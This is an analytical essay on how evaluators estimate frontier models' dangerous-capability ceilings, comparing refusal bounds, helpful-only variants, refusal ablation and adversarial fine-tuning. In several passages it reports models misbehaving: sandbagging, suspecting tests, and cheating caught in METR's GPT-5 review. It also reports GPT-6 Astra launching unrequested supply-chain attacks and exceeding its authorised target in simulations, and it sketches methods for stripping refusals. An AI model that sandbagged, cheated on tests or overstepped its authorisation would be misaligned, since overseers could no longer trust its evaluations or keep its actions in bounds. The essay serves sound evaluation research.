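When refusals are rare, it matters little how evaluators handle them. With the content filters off, GPT-5.5 refused no questions on SecureBio's virology and molecular biology tests and 4.9 percent of questions on its test of rare expert knowledge. On tests like these, the bounds are so close that a helpful-only variant could correct the score by only a few points.

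### Switching off only the classifiers

SecureBio's GPT-5.5 results came from a related shortcut, turning off the deployment classifiers without changing the model's training. This removes one source of refusals with almost no effort. Whether these classifiers are on is also the main difference between Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

Mythos keeps its trained refusals, so the bounds can still be far apart. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 percent of malicious coding requests, which would make the interval about 90 points wide on a hazard test worded the same way. On permitted security work, it helped 98.4 percent of the time, and the interval would be less than two points wide.

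OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Daybreak Blue, a less restricted setting for vetted defenders. In the standard setting, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Under Daybreak Blue, it completed 92 percent. If almost all the failures in the standard setting were refusals or blocks, the bounds there would run from 2.4 to nearly 100 percent, and the Daybreak Blue result would put the true figure near the top. But even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of requests in a separate evaluation of arbitrary, often clearly offensive, cyber tasks, so a score from that evaluation would mostly measure the remaining restrictions.

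A score from Fable itself is harder to adjust, because when an older model answers a task that Fable blocked, the answer counts as a success or failure and not as a refusal. Even the lower bound may therefore include work that Fable didn't do. How often this happens also varies between releases. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with a larger drop in cybersecurity than in biology. That change alone could raise Fable's score on a security test, so a tester who uses Fable has to record which model answered each task and count every substituted answer as a refusal.

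## The case for training the model on the hazardous task

Counting every refusal as a success corrects for the tasks a model declined, but not for those it tried and failed. A model may fail because the task is beyond it, or because nobody trained it to do that kind of work well. Developers spend most of post-training on skills their customers want, such as coding, and some remove hazardous material from the pretraining data. Someone who wanted a weapons adviser would train for different skills. A helpful-only variant that never refuses may therefore still perform well below what the model could do after a little more training.

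The last section's formula for the refusal-free score, *s + x × r*, leaves out the share *f* of tasks that the model tried and failed. If further training would let it solve a fraction *y* of those:

*score after training = s + x × r + y × f*

A helpful-only variant measures the first two terms. If it solves 70 tasks out of 100 and fails 30, and training turns a third of those failures into successes, the score rises to 80. A threshold of 75 would fall between the two results. (The formula assumes that training doesn't cost the model any tasks it could already solve, which isn't guaranteed.)

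Testers try to measure this higher score with adversarial fine-tuning. They train the model both to comply and to do well on the hazardous task, then run the hazard tests on the fine-tuned model.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they tried to find out, before the release, how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. They objected that developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, although a determined attacker can train that version further.

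The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but who could not build a model of similar quality from scratch. To stand in for this attacker, they used OpenAI's internal training system, which is probably better than what most real attackers would have.

They first made an anti-refusal version to serve as the helpful-only baseline. It refused close to 0 percent of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk in OpenAI's framework, because the model was not close to the High threshold there and they doubted that a little more training would change this.

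The biology training mainly aimed to make the model better at browsing the web and at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had previously found that browsing substantially raised scores on biology tests, and finding protocol mistakes was where the model was furthest behind human experts. The cybersecurity training aimed to make the model better at capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

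### What the training added in biology

The researchers compared the biology version with a helpful-only version of o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI later used three of the four tests in the table for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison with the tacit-knowledge threshold comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

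| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit lab knowledge | 80% | Below | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

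gpt-oss's one-point lead over o3 is uncertain. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final copy of gpt-oss, while the model card covers the release version and puts o3 first. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3 on the same test. Either way, the two models were about level.

In four further tests by SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

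The comparison with the helpful-only baseline supports task-specific training less than the general argument would suggest. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to the anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. Refusals mattered mainly on the long-form questions, where the released model scored zero because it would not answer; it rarely refused on the other tests. The specialist biology data therefore seems to have added little, and a helpful-only variant with a good browser would probably have scored close to the specially trained model.

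A more determined effort may well have found more. The researchers acknowledge that their specialist data was small and did not cover all the relevant skills, that their tools were basic, and that they did no further pretraining. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data, and an attacker might use further pretraining to restore what was removed.

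Wallace and colleagues looked for signs that reducing gpt-oss's biology data had weakened the model. They compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. After both were trained not to refuse, they scored about the same on biology, which suggests that an attacker wouldn't gain much quickly by restoring the data. This evidence is indirect because o4-mini is a different model, not gpt-oss with the data restored.

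### Why the cybersecurity training did little

The cybersecurity model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. It scored 3 points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card. The tests also included five simulated networks that require a sequence of steps to attack, and no model completed any of them unaided.

Removing refusals and adding a browser had helped in biology but made little difference in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused on the cybersecurity tests. The trained model didn't try to use its browser in 74 percent of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools, or giving up on a promising approach too early. The model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, so more practice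 on security puzzles did not fix these failures.

The researchers also tried training on successful examples and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker could manage that when searching public source code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

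### How the result informed the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. This finding was one of the reasons OpenAI decided to publish the weights.

OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. It at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the testing, and both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on these tests. OpenAI did not give the other open models the extra training or the same tools, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could do with those models, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion about added risk.

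But if each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one released, small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous level without any single release appearing to cause it. Wallace and colleagues make this point and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

The absolute judgement depended heavily on one test, published lab protocols. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before release, noted that o3 already exceeded the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, although OpenAI had classified it as below High. METR therefore urged OpenAI to train gpt-oss on material more like the protocols test, and OpenAI added some. The model still fell short of the experts, which is better evidence than the same result without that training would have been.

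METR also asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them. A reader can therefore see that the fine-tuned model missed the expert score on published protocols, but can't tell whether passing would have changed the decision.

The comparison with o3 is also limited because the researchers trained gpt-oss for the tasks but did not train o3 for them. That comparison is reasonable for deciding whether gpt-oss had reached a level OpenAI considered acceptable, but it doesn't show how much o3 would have improved with the same training.

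### Whether other developers have followed

For open-weight models, the idea has gained support. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a "necessary step" before release. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, produced the framework jointly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks, also recommends measuring performance after adversarial fine-tuning.

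*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider malicious fine-tuning, but adds that it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. In the gpt-oss study, for example, the researchers could describe what they tried but could not show that a different method wouldn't have done better.

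Some developers instead rely on comparisons with other open models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that releasing a coding model was unlikely to add catastrophic risk in chemistry and biology because the model scored at or below similar open models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection ran its automated biology tests on Beam, with refusals in place, and on 12 other open models, and rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited".

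Beam came first on SecureBio's human pathogen test with 61 percent, though four other models were within a point of it. On the test of evading DNA-order screening, it averaged 27.9 percent and came eleventh. Counting only its best of three attempts at each task raised its score to 51.6 percent and its rank to fifth. Reflection attributes the difference to inconsistent choices and execution. Task-specific training might well reduce this inconsistency, so Beam's average is a weak guide to what a capable attacker could get from it. Comparing released models doesn't show which has the most room to improve.

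Closed-model developers have mostly tested helpful-only variants without training them on the hazardous task. A Future of Life Institute comparison of seven developers, based on system cards from mid-2025, found that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested models without safety mitigations but reported no training on specific hazardous tasks. The tests of Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra described earlier also used helpful-only variants.

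In a partial exception, OpenAI tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini before applying it to gpt-oss, and gave outside reviewers the preliminary results and transcripts. So the developer, at least, can use the method on a closed model. OpenAI published the method as a way to decide whether to release weights.

### Objections to doing this for closed models

Adversarial fine-tuning is expensive because it takes computing power, training staff and domain experts, and a developer would have to repeat much of the work for each major model and each kind of hazard. Even OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model it compared with gpt-oss in this way. METR's reviewers could propose only improvements that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, so the length of the release process also limits how much the testers can do.

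The training can also invalidate the tests. OpenAI could not report the cybersecurity model's scores on the high-school and collegiate challenges because it had trained the model on them. If test questions or close copies get into the training data, the model may score well by remembering answers, and the developer may overestimate the danger. Training on hazard questions also leaves fewer for testing, which is a bigger problem when good ones are hard to write.

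If the training succeeds, the developer has created the kind of dangerous model it was worried about. Wallace and colleagues did not release their fine-tuned weights and described the training only at a high level. But a stolen copy of such weights would be more dangerous than a stolen helpful-only variant, because the model would be better at the harmful task as well as willing to do it.

The main doubt about this training is whether it assumes a realistic attacker. Someone who uses a closed model through a website can jailbreak it but can't retrain it. Wallace and colleagues themselves used the helpful-only o3 as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by using jailbreaks or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Tse and colleagues go further, saying that developers can assess closed models as deployed, with their refusal training and monitoring in place, which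 would mean that even a helpful-only score overstates the risk.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, even of open-weight models, though it warns against treating this as evidence of safety. Fine-tuning frontier models also takes substantial computing power and expertise, which rules out most amateurs.

### Stolen weights and fine-tuning access

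The answer to this doubt is that a closed model's weights can be stolen, which puts the thief in the same position as someone who downloaded an open model. Anyone able to steal a frontier developer's weights would probably also have the resources to train the model further, or be able to sell the weights to someone who does. After that training, expertise matters less. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can modify an open-weight model and publish the result for ordinary users to run. The same would be true of a stolen model that leaked.

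Fine-tuning services are a more common route. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that such services make the distinction between open and closed models less clear.

This evidence is about removing refusals, which is easier than teaching a hazardous skill. A customer who wanted to teach one would face the developer's checks on training data. But Wallace and colleagues note that a model can also gain dangerous abilities as a by-product of training for ordinary science or security work, and a developer would find it hard to reject such data. METR gives a similar example, in which a biology start-up could retrain an open-weight model for its own purposes and then publish it. OpenAI had placed that case outside the scope of METR's review.

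The case for adversarial fine-tuning is much stronger for a closed model that customers can fine-tune extensively, or whose weights are poorly protected, than for one that outsiders can only prompt. A developer that offers no fine-tuning and has a strong argument that its weights are secure can reasonably rely on a helpful-only variant, though its conclusion then depends on that argument as well as on the score.

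### Two meanings of "ceiling"

A model's capability ceiling is the best it can do when nothing holds it back. This can mean either what the model can do now, given good prompts, tools and repeated attempts, or what someone could cheaply train it to do.

The first kind of ceiling depends on a particular set of weights and the tools available to the model. The second also depends on the attacker's training budget. The two are equal if the attacker has no money for training, but the second becomes meaningless when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker could build a better model. A useful figure therefore has to assume a stated amount of effort, such as the several million dollars assumed for gpt-oss. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly considered only what a moderately resourced group could achieve.

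Two models with the same capability ceiling now can differ greatly after further training. The Singapore Consensus cites research in which filtering text on biological hazards out of the pretraining data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning those capabilities through fine-tuning as safety methods applied after pretraining did. A filtered model and a model that merely fails to show its knowledge might get equally low scores on a hazard test, yet an attacker could raise the second model's score far more easily. Filtering gives less protection against someone who supplies the missing information directly, because, as Tse and colleagues note, a filtered model can still use hazardous material that it retrieves or receives in a prompt.

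A developer can truthfully report that a model is below a threshold today even though an attacker with its weights could train it past that threshold in a few weeks. If outsiders can only prompt the model, the relevant limit is what it can do without further training. Once they can train it, the developer has to estimate what it could do after training and say how much effort that estimate assumes.

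## Which method comes closest to the capability ceiling

A helpful-only variant trained by the developer probably comes closest to what a model can do today, if the developer makes it from the final weights and checks it for lost ability and sandbagging. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody appears to have published a study that runs the same hazard tests on a developer-trained variant and a refusal-removed version of the same model.

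A few studies come close to answering this question. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* compared an ablated copy and a trained copy of the same Qwen model, but only on behaviour, not capability. Dombrowski and colleagues measured capability after ablation and after fine-tuning, but had no developer-trained variant for comparison.

One older experiment allows a small comparison between refusal removal and the refusal adjustment. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024) tested the model with tools on 28 harmful tasks, such as trying to persuade people not to vote. The released model completed 18 tasks and refused 7, so its refusal-free score is between 18 and 25 out of 28, or 64 to 89 percent. After ablation, the model completed 26 tasks, or 93 percent.

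Ablation recovered one more task than the adjustment allowed for. The extra task may be due to luck, or one of the released model's three ordinary failures may have been a disguised refusal. The ablated model did slightly worse on a small set of benign tasks, but the drop was not statistically significant. The harmful tasks were too easy to reveal a modest loss of ability, since the model could do nearly all of them.

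### A worked comparison

Suppose a model's true capability on a hazard test is 60 percent and the developer's threshold is 55 percent. The model should cross the threshold, but whether its measured score does depends on which version the tester uses. The table is based on the assumption that the model refuses tasks it could solve at the same rate as tasks it couldn't.

| Version tested | Refuses | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | True capability needed to score 55% |
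|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 40% | 36.0% | 76.0% | 91.7% |
| Refusal-removed model, capability reduced to 56% | 5% | 53.2% | 58.2% | 62.0% |
| Helpful-only variant | 3% | 58.2% | 61.2% | 56.7% |
| Helpful-only variant that sandbags on another 10% of tasks | 3% | 52.2% | 55.2% | 63.2% |

Going by the plain scores, the helpful-only variant that does not sandbag is the only model that crosses the threshold. The refusal-removed model and the sandbagging variant both miss it by less than three points.

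All four versions cross the threshold if the tester counts refusals as successes, but crossing it would then be very weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A released model that refuses 40 percent of tasks would reach an adjusted score of 55 percent even if its true capability were only 25 percent.

The last column is a better guide to how close each method comes. A perfect method would have 55 percent there. The helpful-only variant is off by less than two points at full effort, and the refusal-removed model by seven. The choice between methods matters a lot for a model whose true capability is between about 57 and 63 percent, but hardly at all at 80 percent, where every version except the unadjusted released model would cross the threshold.

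The four-point loss assumed for the refusal-removed model is pessimistic, close to the worst average loss that Young measured. But the assumed 5 percent refusal rate is optimistic, because Young's edited models averaged 32 percent. At that rate, the refusal-removed model would score 38.1, barely above the released one.

Young also found that a model can stop refusing without giving harmful help. One classifier labeled 16.8 percent of all the edited models' replies as neither refusals nor harmful. Such replies would probably count as ordinary failures in a hazard test, and counting refusals as successes would not correct for them.

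The sandbagging rate in the table is a guess. If it is right, sandbagging lowers the helpful-only variant's score more than editing lowers the refusal-removed model's. An edit that did no damage and left a 2 percent refusal rate would score 58.8, higher than both helpful-only variants. The case for the developer's variant therefore depends on the developer checking that it does not sandbag.

### Why the highest score counts

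Refusals, damage from editing and sandbagging can all make a model fail a task it could have solved, but none of them helps it solve a task beyond its ability. A success is therefore much stronger evidence about capability than a failure, and a tester with several scores should treat the highest as the lower bound.

Averaging the scores would be a mistake. In the example, the released model scored 36.0 percent, the refusal-removed model 53.2 and the better helpful-only variant 58.2. Their average is 49.1 percent, well below the threshold. Adding another badly made variant would lower the average further without making the model any less capable. On GPT-6 Astra's protein test, OpenAI used the higher of its two scores instead of averaging them.

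The adjusted score of 76 only sets an upper limit on how much the refusals could have lowered the model's score. It doesn't count as the highest score because the model never solved the refused tasks.

A tester can sometimes get a higher bound by counting the tasks that at least one version solved. If the released model solved two tasks that the helpful-only variant failed, the combined total would be two higher than the variant's. This works well for tasks that are nearly impossible to solve by luck, such as building a working exploit, but badly for multiple-choice questions, where enough versions would eventually get every question right by guessing.

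Luck can also inflate the highest score. Suppose five versions all have a true score of 52 percent, and the tester gives each 100 tasks. Each measured score has a standard error of about five points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will average about 58 percent, which is above the threshold even though every true score is below it.

The remedy is to choose the best version on one set of tasks and score it on another. In Young's results, the editing method that removed the most refusals on the prompts used for selection was also the best on fresh prompts in only 7 of 12 cases.

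Cheating can also raise a score without any of the ability the test is meant to measure. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. Such a review can therefore catch scores that are too high as well as too low. An agent that finds the answer key is still a concern for testers, but its score no longer measures how well it can attack a network or design an experiment.

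A score from a version trained on the hazardous task is a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the model only if the attacker can also train it.

### Whether the variant is a fair copy

The highest score is a lower bound on the ability of the model tested. Developers often test a model other than the one they release, and the bound applies to the released model only if the two are closely matched.

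OpenAI's o1 is a well-documented early case. In the system card OpenAI published in December 2024, o1 did worse than its preview version on some tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that OpenAI had run its tests for severe risks on an earlier snapshot, which was worse at following instructions. Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card was named for the released model but largely described a weaker one. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released version and got no substantive reply.

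The card said its results were a lower bound, which a weaker snapshot can provide. But OpenAI used them to rate o1 as low risk for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. Mowshowitz points out that calling a model safe requires an upper bound.

Earlier snapshots are not always weaker. The version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested, codenamed Model 3 Early, was reportedly better at AI research than the released model. Mowshowitz, who quotes this description, notes that the two are reasonably close. His quotation is second-hand, and outsiders would struggle to check the size of the gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

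The evidence on the gap is rough. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished the training run for Model 3 in August or September, which left it weeks or months to change the model before release. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) noticed that two early internal models on METR's chart of a general capability index have the same dates as public models and differ from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points. That is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

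Mowshowitz's rule of thumb is that five points on this index roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a given task, so 1.7 points would raise the chance by about a quarter. A model that solved 20 out of 100 hard tasks would then solve 25. This estimate is very informal, because dprkay only inferred from the dates that the models were versions of each other, and a general index may not track ability at AI research.

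Mowshowitz also thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it under a policy threshold for AI that speeds up the company's own research. He has no direct evidence, and ordinary late training changes could have had the same effect. Anthropic also announced the day after the release that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so it would have gained little by weakening this one.

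A snapshot that is stronger than the released model overstates what a customer can get from that model. It may still be the right one for assessing the risk from theft, since a thief could take the snapshot instead. And if the released model lost some ability late in training, an attacker with its weights might be able to restore it with a little fine-tuning.

A variant made from the right snapshot can still be a poor copy, because training a model to comply may change other things about it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports this for GPT-4o.

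Testers can compare the abilities of a helpful-only variant and the released model by giving both harmless tasks. Bowen and colleagues expect a model without safety mitigations to do at least about as well on these tasks as the released one. If the variant does clearly better, the released model may have lost some ability during its safety training, or the variant may have had training that the released model didn't.

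The newest Claude models show how closely two versions of the same model should score in a fair comparison. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on scientific research, and that Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3 percent. That 0.7-point gap could easily be noise or the effect of a few blocked requests. If a helpful-only variant scored 65 percent on the same test, the larger gap would need an explanation.

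### An experiment that would settle the question

A developer could compare the methods directly by making every version from a single training run:

| Version | How to make it | Purpose of including it |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | The full post-training | Sets the standard on harmless tasks, and gives the refusal bounds on hazardous ones |
| Helpful-only, never trained to refuse | The same post-training without the harmlessness part | Tests whether leaving that part out changes other abilities |
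| Helpful-only, trained out of refusing | Anti-refusal training on the finished model | Tests whether starting from the finished model is better |
| Refusal-removed | Published editing and fine-tuning methods, applied to the finished weights | Measures what an outsider's methods cost |
| Task-trained | Further training of the better helpful-only variant on the hazardous task | Measures how much more an attacker could add |

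Developers know how to build two models that differ only in safety training, as Yuan and colleagues did to study safe completions. They also compared two of OpenAI's production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, but acknowledged that this comparison was less clean because those models differed in many other ways. Most comparisons of hazard scores between models have the same weakness.

The developer would also have to put equal effort into eliciting each version's abilities, because the test setup can greatly affect the results. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, timed by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) switched to new tasks and new testing software, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, though the models had not changed. If a developer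 tested its own variant with well-tuned tools and an ablated model with generic ones, the tools could easily account for more of the difference than the editing.

A prompt that testers refined on the released model may suit the ablated one badly, so it would be fairer to give each version the same number of hours of prompt and tool development than to use identical prompts. A model can need a lot of this work. When METR tested o1, it judged that about 70 percent of the model's failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. If a model solves 40 out of 100 tasks and 70 percent of its failures are spurious, fixing them could raise its score to as much as 82, a bigger change than any difference between variants in the worked example.

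Long agentic tasks should make up much of the test, because small losses from editing can add up over many steps, but such tasks are in short supply. As The Decoder reported, METR estimated in March 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, and on a five-task test, one lucky success raises the score by 20 percentage points. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

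Each hazardous task should have a harmless twin that needs the same skills and about the same number of steps. A task to break into a simulated company network, for example, could be paired with one to diagnose a fault in a similar network using the same tools. Different patterns of results would then have different explanations:

- If the ablated model does worse than the released one on the harmless twins, the editing has damaged its general ability.
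- If it matches the released model there but falls behind the helpful-only variant on the hazardous tasks without refusing, the editing may have left it worse at harmful work specifically. Orgad and colleagues produced a model like this on purpose.
- If the helpful-only variant matches the others on the harmless twins but falls behind the ablated model on the hazardous tasks, it may be sandbagging.

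To tell sandbagging apart from the other explanations, the testers would also have to read the models' reasoning and record when a model expresses suspicion that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model. If one version suspects a test much more often than another, a difference in their scores may reflect that suspicion rather than ability.

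The main obstacle is the number of attempts needed. A tester who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 60 and 56 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, needs about 2,400 independent attempts per version. Giving every version the same tasks would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot, but testing would still be expensive when one attempt can take an AI agent many hours. A developer could start with shorter tasks to find large differences and save the long ones for versions that score similarly.

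OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would be a convenient first model to test. OpenAI has already made an anti-refusal version and versions trained on hazardous tasks. Because the weights are public, outside groups could contribute their best refusal-removed versions. OpenAI could then run all of them on its private biology tests without revealing the questions or how it trained its own variants. But the result might not hold for much larger models, since Dombrowski and colleagues could not make a good ablated version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. A developer would have to repeat at least part of the experiment at the scale of its current flagship.

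## What external evaluators lose when only developers hold the variant

External evaluators could not run most of the experiment proposed in the last section, because every version in it starts from weights that a closed-model developer keeps private. They test closed models, often before release, but the developer decides which version they get and on what terms.

### Kinds of access

How much an evaluator can learn from a low score depends on its access:

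| Access | What can still hold the score down |
|---|---|
| Public interface | Deployment classifiers, trained refusals, limits on the number of requests |
| Released model with classifiers off | Trained refusals |
| Helpful-only variant on the developer's servers | Faults in the variant, which the evaluator can't repair |
| The weights | Whatever the evaluator lacks in skill, time or computing power |

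When an external evaluator can only query a helpful-only variant, the developer still chooses the snapshot, decides how to train the refusals away, and can end the access at any time.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access by how much of the model the evaluator can see. An evaluator with black-box access sends prompts and reads the replies, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word, and can include fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access covers all the internals.

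Helpful-only variants have been classed as black-box access because the evaluator still sees only outputs. This classification is a sensible measure of how many trade secrets the developer exposes, but a poor guide to how much evaluators can learn from a hazard score. On multiple-choice tests, grey-box access can partly stand in for the variant. For models that would have refused, Dombrowski and colleagues got answers by checking which letter the model rated most probable. This wouldn't work for a long task with tools, where the model has to do the work before anyone can score it.

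Charnock and colleagues also count information and time as parts of access. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This is a minimal disclosure in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, and it doesn't show how closely the two sets of results agreed.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In one to three weeks, an evaluator can try known prompts and public benchmarks but usually can't build new tools or rerun failed tests. If a developer lent out a helpful-only variant for a few days, the refusals would be gone but the elicitation would probably be shallow.

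### What developers have allowed

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an edition of its AI Safety Index that compared the access eight developers had given outside testers. Much of the information comes from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Deepest access given to any outsider | Longest continuous access |
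|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | 2 to 3 weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not stated |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Released model with filters off | 3 to 5 weeks |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release snapshots; deepest level not stated | Not stated |
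| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | Nothing mentioned | Nothing mentioned |

OpenAI's entry puts helpful-only and base models in a single category, but a base model has had only pretraining and would do badly on most hazard tests. The record also gives only the deepest access that any tester had. Nine outside groups tested GPT-5, including METR, SecureBio, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a reader can't tell which of them used a model that didn't refuse.

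xAI and Google did not name their outside testers, so nobody can ask those testers what they had. Z.ai's openness is less of a concession than OpenAI's, since Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM models.

Evaluators are also limited in what they can publish. After a model's release, OpenAI let them freely publish results from tests of the deployed version. A non-disclosure agreement covered pre-release work, which they could publish only with OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI had the final say over what went into the system card. A helpful-only variant is never the deployed version, so publishing results from one would presumably need approval.

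By 2026 at least one outside group, SecureBio, had clearly used such a variant, in its tests of the "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI's access has varied more. AISI says its standard practice in cyber tests was to have the developer's classifiers switched off and to allow internet access, to measure a model's maximum capability. Switching off the classifiers leaves the model's trained refusals in place. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told the technology news site ITPro that AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

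The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI had run Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. In simulations, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.)

This test measured what Astra tends to do, not the most it can do, so leaving the trained refusals in place was the right choice. It also shows what outsiders can add. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts OpenAI's launch announcement with the outside tests described in its system card. OpenAI announced that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never had. The tests differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the announcement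 would have thought Astra was better behaved than Sol in every respect.

In September 2026, Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that similar American organisations got access and that this was the first time AISI had missed an Anthropic model. Nobody has confirmed the reason. UK officials saw it as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. In June the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which may have been a factor, but only the timing suggests this.

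AISI did more testing in November. Help Net Security reports that AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release, but it doesn't report whether any of them had a version without trained refusals.

### What outsiders can't establish

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 hazardous tasks on a released model with its classifiers off. The model solves 30, fails 20 and refuses 50, so it would solve between 30 and 80 if it never refused. The developer's threshold is 60, and it reports that its private variant solved 45. The evaluator's result is consistent with 45, but also with 75, which is above the threshold. If both used the same tools and prompts, the evaluator could dispute only a reported score below 30 or above 80.

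Harmlessness training makes the released model safer, but it also raises the refusal rate, which widens the interval and makes it harder for anyone outside the company to check how dangerous the model would be without that training.

An evaluator can still refute a claim of incapability if the released model does something the developer said it couldn't. But the evaluator can't confirm such a claim, and a government would want confirmation before relying on it.

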